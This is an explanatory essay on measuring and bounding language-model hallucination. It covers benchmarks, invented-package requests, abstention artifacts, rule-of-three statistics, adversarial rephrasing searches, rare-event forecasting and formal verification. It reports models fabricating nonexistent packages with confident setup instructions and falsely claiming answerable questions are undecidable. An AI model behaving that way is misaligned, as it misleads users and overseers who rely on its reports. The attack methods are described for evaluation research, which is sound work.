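In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, is 46, so it gets 22% of all questions wrong. That is 69% of the questions it does not answer correctly, a share known as the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer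 wrong ones.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The rate leaves out questions that the model answers correctly, so if Argon answered half of the 3,000 questions correctly, it would still give 60 wrong answers. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports 4.2% for Carbon, citing an update of 7 November. Artificial Analysis listed 11% for Carbon at the start of that month, so either the update changed Carbon's result or Voss confused the two models. Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but the rate is not a share of all questions.

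A model with little knowledge can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Hallucination rates are much higher when models write long answers about specialised subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 (the system card), in which models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated on as little as 1% of LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*'s own test, the same family's rates ranged from 65% to 85%. The models did not use web search in either test.

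*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts tell the model to cite sources for its factual claims. Except in programming, grading then has four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims and their citations from the answers.
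2. It searches the web for evidence, and software downloads the full text of the most relevant sources, including PDFs.
3. The grader checks whether the cited source exists and the citation is accurate.
4. It checks whether the source supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but claims that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A program that only checked whether cited papers exist would accept this claim.

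The table shows how often each check failed on the research questions, along with the overall hallucination rate averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Wrong or missing source | Source does not support claim | Overall rate, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 53.8% |
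| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 38.2% |

Web search removed most of the bad citations but left many claims that the cited sources did not support. A model can find a paper's title in a search result, but it has to read the paper to report its contents accurately. Fan and colleagues note that many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. In some subjects, hallucination rates rose slightly with search. Opus 4.5's rate in programming went from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases went from 33.5% to 35.6%.

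These rates measure whether the cited source supports each claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. In programming, where models rarely cite sources, the grader looks for nonexistent packages and functions, and a single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination. The overall rate therefore averages the share of responses in programming with the share of claims in other fields. The automatic grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, it agreed with them 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

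Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model treats its earlier answers as evidence. The rate rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming, where later questions tended to be narrower.

The models in this study are older than those in the version 1.1 results, so newer models may do better.

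### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For art and research, they used the same question templates to ask about invented items and real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models usually abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones.

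Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one may have left a few. For the real title, the model has a small chance of guessing correctly, and its training may have rewarded such guesses. This fits a finding by Anthropic's researchers that when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised a name, the features that make it decline weakened. A test that uses only invented subjects could therefore make a model look safer than it is. A model that declines to describe a nonexistent painting may still invent a date for a real one that it has barely encountered.

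Invented subjects are easier to grade, however, because a right answer about an obscure real one could be either knowledge or luck.

### Programming requests that nobody can fulfil

Models do not always recognise invented subjects, especially when a request assumes they exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that cannot be fulfilled as stated and gave them to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some requests asked for code that uses nonexistent packages (ready-made code that programmers install by name), and others asked for something mathematically impossible.

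Dasu and colleagues distinguish code hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without replacing what it relies on. A sorting program with a wrong boundary has a bug, because the method is real and a small change fixes it. Importing a nonexistent package is a hallucination, because no debugging can make the package exist. Their examples of programs that could never exist include one that decides the halting problem and one that shrinks every possible file without losing information.

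One request is for an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. This is impossible because the program must remember which items it has already seen. Another is for a system that guarantees agreement between computers on a network with no limit on message delays, even if one computer crashes. No deterministic method can guarantee that the computers eventually agree.

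To check that models were not refusing everything, the researchers added 91 solvable requests, each made with the smallest possible change to an impossible one. The solvable version of the network request, for example, lets the computers use time limits. A language model graded all 6,137 responses using a note that explained why each impossible request could not be met. Its grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

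Across all models, 54% of responses to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were valid responses that did not refuse, such as those that corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so avoiding needless refusals does not explain their failure to refuse impossible ones.

Larger models were much better than small ones at recognising impossible tasks, but their advantage was smaller at recognising things that merely do not exist. The table shows hallucination rates by model size.

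| Parameters | Theoretically impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When a user asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package, the model supplied an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Invented package names can break code, and an attacker can also publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it.

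The difference between the columns may come from the training data. Many texts explain that a famous problem is unsolvable, but no text lists every package name that nobody has used. "dotenv-vault-lite" also looks like an ordinary package name. Models hallucinated on 94% of requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages, but on 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package. A lookup in the public package registry would expose many of the invented names but would miss some false claims. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the code could run, and the falsehood was in a comment, a name or the explanation.

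Most hallucinated responses (66%) contained no warning. In another 19%, the model mentioned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count these as hallucinations, which matches the strict rule that a hedge does not excuse a fabrication. They also count cases where a model used up its output limit on reasoning and never answered, although these are not fabrications. Without them, the rate for MiniMax-M3, the best model in the study, would fall from 23% to about 18%.

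The hallucination rate also varied with wording. It was 64% for requests for an example for internal documentation and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the groups contained different tasks. The researchers estimate the gap between the documentation wording and wordings that ask a question at 8 to 34 percentage points.

The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model only 15%. Adding more requests for invented JavaScript packages would therefore probably raise nearly every model's fabrication rate. The test covered only open-weight models, not the leading products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and each model responded to each request only once.

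### Whether reasoning helps

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models abstain from questions they should decline for various reasons, such as missing context. Fan and colleagues cite its finding that reasoning makes models abstain less, although developers might hope that reasoning before answering would help a model notice when a question has no answer.

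The effect of reasoning on abstention seems to depend on the model. In Fan and colleagues' short-question experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. In the programming study, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, and a non-reasoning model of the same size on 37%. Those two models differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Where reasoning models abstain less, one possible cause is their training on solvable problems, which can reduce abstention.

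### How an "unknown" option changes the result

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the answer options it is given. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false given the premises. They asked each question with the options "True" and "False", and again with "Unknown" added.

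Adding the extra option reduced accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Models chose it 34.5% of the time, although it was never correct. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science and medicine.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and models chose these almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. A more charitable reading is possible, because a person choosing between "True", "False" and "Cerulean" might also assume that the third option was for undecided cases.

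When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which models had abstained, the models were right about 66% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models had useful information, but a model that knew the answer to a third of these questions and guessed on the rest would do equally well. Whether they should have abstained depends on the penalty for errors. At 66% confidence, answering is worthwhile with a penalty of 1 but not with a penalty of 3.

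The models' written reasoning is better evidence that some abstentions were unnecessary. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", a separate classifier labeled the model's reasoning as having already reached the right answer. The classifier is imperfect, but the researchers also checked 300 examples by hand.

A test that offers "Unknown" as an answer can record fewer fabrications than one that does not, even with the same model and questions. To find out whether a model abstains on the right questions, testers need to offer "Unknown" on both solvable and unsolvable ones. A model that chose it a third of the time on each kind would show no ability to tell them apart.

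Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained because they themselves could not answer the question or because nobody could. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. A system that passed this explanation on to its users would avoid inventing an answer but would falsely claim that the question was undecidable.

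## What a clean test record says about untested inputs

In published tests, almost every model that answers questions fabricates some answers, but a better system might complete a whole test without fabricating any. Under ideal conditions, such a clean record puts an upper limit on how often the system fabricates, though the limit is never zero. These conditions concern how testers choose and grade the questions and what users later ask, and real tests rarely meet all of them.

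### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n questions at random from those that users will ask, put each one to the system once, and find no fabrications. Let p be the probability that the system fabricates on a random question from this source. The chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high fabrication rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

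(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system fabricates nothing in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its fabrication rate at about 3/n. For a system that fabricated nothing on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the bound would be 3/4,326, or 0.069%. A service that receives a billion similar questions a day could still produce up to about 690,000 fabrications daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials and would still allow up to 1,000 fabrications a day. Hintsanen's safeguards brought two models to zero hallucinations on 50 questions, but for a test that small the bound is 6%.

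The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It is not the probability that this system's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from such prior beliefs. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

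t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. If we count questions instead of hours, a system that has given 4,326 clean answers has a 50% chance of giving another 4,326, and about a four-in-a-million chance of giving another billion.

### Repeated questions and imperfect graders

The n in these formulas counts independent questions. Suppose testers produce 4,326 questions from 43 templates by changing the names, and the model handles all questions from the same template alike. Then n is effectively 43, and the bound rises to about 7%.

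A model that picks tokens at random can also pass a question once and fail it later. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with 347 multiple-choice questions on which every model they studied gave the right option the highest probability. When they asked Meta's Llama-3-8B each unaltered question 30 times, it gave at least one wrong answer with a false explanation on 64% of the questions. The rule of three still holds for such a model, because p averages over the random choice of tokens as well as the choice of question. But a clean test does not guarantee that the model will keep passing any individual question. To bound the fabrication rate on one question at one in a million, a tester who relied on sampling would have to ask it three million times.

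Graders make mistakes too. If a grader overlooks 10% of fabrications at random, a record that looks clean only limits the fabrications that the grader would catch, whose rate is 0.9p. The bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(0.9 × 4,326) = 0.077%

A miss rate of 10% is realistic, because the language model that Liang and colleagues used as a grader caught 90% of the hallucinations one human annotator had identified. The correction is small only because it assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every kind of fabrication. If a grader always accepts invented court cases with a plausible citation, no number of clean trials can set an upper bound on how often the system invents them.

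Developers can measure a grader's miss rate by planting known fabrications among the answers. By the rule of three, though, a grader that catches all of 30 planted fabrications might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible since their earlier paper, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging outputs now matter more than the number of trials.

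### Lessons from safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to run a system to see one failure if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

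| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Repairing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and each repair improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

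A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The problem is worse for language models, because retraining a model to stop one fabrication changes parameters that it uses for many other answers. Testers therefore cannot assume that the old version's clean record applies to the new one. Changes to the search tool or the standing instructions can have the same effect.

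The arithmetic also applies to language models because it depends only on the number of trials, but the practical obstacle is checking the answers. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. Developers can similarly run many copies of a chatbot at once, so asking three million questions is feasible. But Butler and Finelli warn that judging a program's output can take much longer than running the program. If a person needed five minutes to check each answer, three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

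Engineers have tried to get around the limits of testing by building several versions of a program and comparing their outputs. This works well if the versions fail independently, but both papers reject that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose two checkers each miss half the fabrications on the hardest 2% of questions and none elsewhere, so each misses 1% overall. If their misses were independent across all questions, both would miss the same fabrication 0.01% of the time. Even if their misses are unrelated within the hard questions, the figure is 0.5%, fifty times as high.

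A developer's past success is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products of a method met their targets, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer with no prior knowledge. After five successful models, that chance would be 6/7, or about 86%.

Some writers draw less pessimistic conclusions from this work. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. The level of reliability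 that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the confidence they need.

### When use differs from the test

The rule of three does not cover kinds of question that the test left out. Suppose 1% of users' questions are about local officials and the test had none. The system could fabricate an answer to every one of them and still have a clean test record, so the overall bound for 4,326 clean trials rises from 0.069% to about 1.07%. Developers can set a tighter bound if they know how much usage might change. If no question becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test source, the bound rises at most tenfold, to 0.69%. Nobody can promise this for a public chatbot, because users will ask about people and events that did not exist when the testers wrote their questions.

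Developers can also spoil a test by using it to choose which version to release. If 100 versions of a model all fabricate on 0.1% of questions, which is above the bound for a clean SimpleQA record, each has a 1.3% chance of passing all 4,326 questions. If the results are independent, at least one version will pass almost three times in four, and the developer would then release it with a bound that is too low. Correcting for 100 attempts replaces the 3 in the formula with 7.6 and raises the bound to 0.18%. If the developer trained on the questions, no such correction works, because the model may have memorised the answers. Testing the final version once, on questions its developers have not seen, avoids both problems.

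Long conversations create two further problems. If every response has a 0.069% chance of containing a fabrication, a conversation with 50 responses has a 3.4% chance of containing at least one. Later responses may also be worse than the first, since models sometimes repeat references they invented earlier, and a test of single questions does not measure this. Testers could count whole conversations as trials, but they cannot replay old ones, because a user's next question depends on the system's last reply. They need people, or programs that imitate people realistically, to talk to the version under test.

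### Searching for a wording that fails

People who look for failures do not choose questions at random, so a bound on the average rate does not protect against them. If a model fabricates on one in a million wordings of a request, even a program that tries wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding a failure within a million attempts. A search that learns from each attempt can be much faster.

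Liang and colleagues built such a search using rephrasings that keep a question's meaning. One example changes "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" to "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The search repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes several rephrasings of the current question.
2. Software measures how likely each one makes the target model to choose a particular wrong option.
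3. A second language model checks that the promising ones still mean the same as the original.
4. The search keeps the most effective rephrasings and starts again from them.

Rephrasing the questions raised the share with at least one false answer in 30 tries from 10% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64% to 81% for Llama-3-8B. The effective wordings were usually longer and more varied than the originals. However, these are old models, and the questions had known answers, so the failures include ordinary errors. Some rephrasings may also have changed the meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, and of the rephrasings it had accepted as equivalent, one reviewer disagreed with 23% and the other with 32%.

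Supplying the evidence does not remove the weakness. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave ten models fixed documents and searched for rephrasings that made the answers depart from those documents. Across three datasets, faithfulness to the documents fell by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Some of this drop may not be fabrication, because two of the five search methods steer the model towards replying "Unable to answer", which is unfaithful when the documents contain the answer but contains no invented facts.

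Sharma and colleagues describe their aim as finding a lower bound on faithfulness, a level below which no rephrasing can push it. Only an exhaustive search could establish that bound. A search can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but if it finds none, a better search still might. Training on the failures that a search finds does not establish the bound either. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that defences built against one search method generally transfer poorly to others.

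### Forecasting failures rarer than the test can show

A clean record is more informative if testers also measure how close the system came to failing. A model that abstains on two questions might have had a 30% chance of fabricating an answer to one and a one-in-a-billion chance on the other, but both count as clean. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each test question and uses the highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set of questions.

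Their method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the level that one question in n reaches, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows by a constant factor. Here is an invented example for fabrication, in which each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent:

| Number of questions, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
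| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

In this case, a test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly find no fabrications, yet the forecast is that one question in 100,000 has at least a 10% chance of producing a fabrication. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results, were too low 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. In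 a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any reply with useful instructions as a success. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method has not been tried on fabrication, so these results do not show how well it would forecast it. Software can calculate even a tiny probability for one exact reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a fabricated birthday can take many forms, and sampling 500 replies cannot reveal a chance of one in a hundred million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their forecasts do not cover users who ask different questions or adapt their attacks.

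Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but with only one, two or four layers. In each case, the event was the model giving a particular token the highest score after a random input. They found the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

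Their best methods used importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to trigger the event and then corrects for this. If p(x) is the real probability of an input and q(x) its probability in the altered sample, each triggering input counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, suppose the altered sample makes every triggering input 1,000 times as common, and 10 of 10,000 inputs trigger the event. The estimated rate is 10/10,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million. If the sample contains no triggering inputs, the estimate is zero even when the real rate is not.

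To avoid this, Wu and Hilton also tried a method that splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. This works only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate the rarest events. Their own method divides the path to a rare event into stages, estimates the chance of passing each stage, and multiplies those chances together. Nine stages that each have a one in ten chance would give one in a billion.

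Which method is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When the two counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the older one in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could win because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a system fabricates too often would probably prefer overestimates. Neither study covers full-size models, and both need a precise description of the inputs and a formal test for the event.

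### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified region. For an image classifier, the proof might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% cannot change the label of a given photograph. The verifier passes ranges of values through the network and calculates which outputs are possible, rather than testing the altered photographs one by one.

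Such calculations can give ranges that are wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the difference between them. The result is always 0, but a verifier that uses the two ranges separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Tracking how both neurons depend on x, or splitting the range into smaller pieces, can narrow the result but takes more computation. For common types of network, the worst-case number of pieces doubles with every neuron.

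In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Later tools have proved properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but typically only for very small changes to one image at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its inputs are far more varied. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Parulekar and Liu's work from July 2026 had the more modest goal of estimating the chance of a rare output, not proving that it never occurs, and it still used models with at most four layers.

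More computing power would not solve the problem of stating what to prove. In the aircraft example, a condition might require one output to stay below another whenever the other aircraft is distant and slow. No such numerical comparison defines "fabricated". Whether "born on 15 June" is a fabrication depends on what the words mean in context, which person they refer to, and whether the system had evidence for the date. A formal condition would need to cover all of this for every possible wording.

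Developers can substitute a narrower condition, such as requiring every response to be either "I don't know" or an entry in an approved table. A small, fixed program that checks the model's output can enforce this condition, so engineers can verify that program instead of the network.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that, even for such a small program, a proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description it relies on may not match the real program and its surroundings. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2011 they accepted that verification tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

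### Evidence for each strength of claim

Engineers often organise test results in a safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The evidence has to match the scope of the claim, so a million clean answers cannot establish a claim about every input.

| Claim | Evidence the argument needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No fabrications in a test | All questions and responses, the exact version of the system, the grading rules, and a sample that people have graded again | A fabrication that the grader missed |
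| A fabrication rate below a stated limit for stated users | A random sample of those users' conversations, kept from the developers; enough trials; a measured miss rate for the grader; monitoring for changes in use | New kinds of question, a change to the system, or a determined attacker |
| No fabrication in a restricted domain | Exact definitions of the domain and of fabrication; a proof that the system releases only permitted answers; checks that the running software matches the proof; for true answers, evidence that the records are correct | An error in the definitions or the proof, or a question that the system wrongly treats as inside the domain |
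| No fabrication on any input | The same kind of proof for every possible input and every route by which text can reach the user | One route that bypasses the check |

For the last two claims, a safety case should also include its writers' level of confidence that the proof and its assumptions hold. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system is perfect from evidence that its failure rate is low. This distinction matters more the more a system is used. If engineers are justifiably 99% confident that a check has no faults, the chance that it ever lets a fabrication through is at most 1%, however many questions it handles. But a system that fabricates on average once in a million questions will almost certainly do so within the first ten million.

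Testing remains useful after a proof because it can expose a wrong assumption, such as an unnoticed route around the check. A single fabrication would refute the guarantee. For a claim about a rate, one fabrication only raises the upper bound. With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 0.11% for 4,326 questions.
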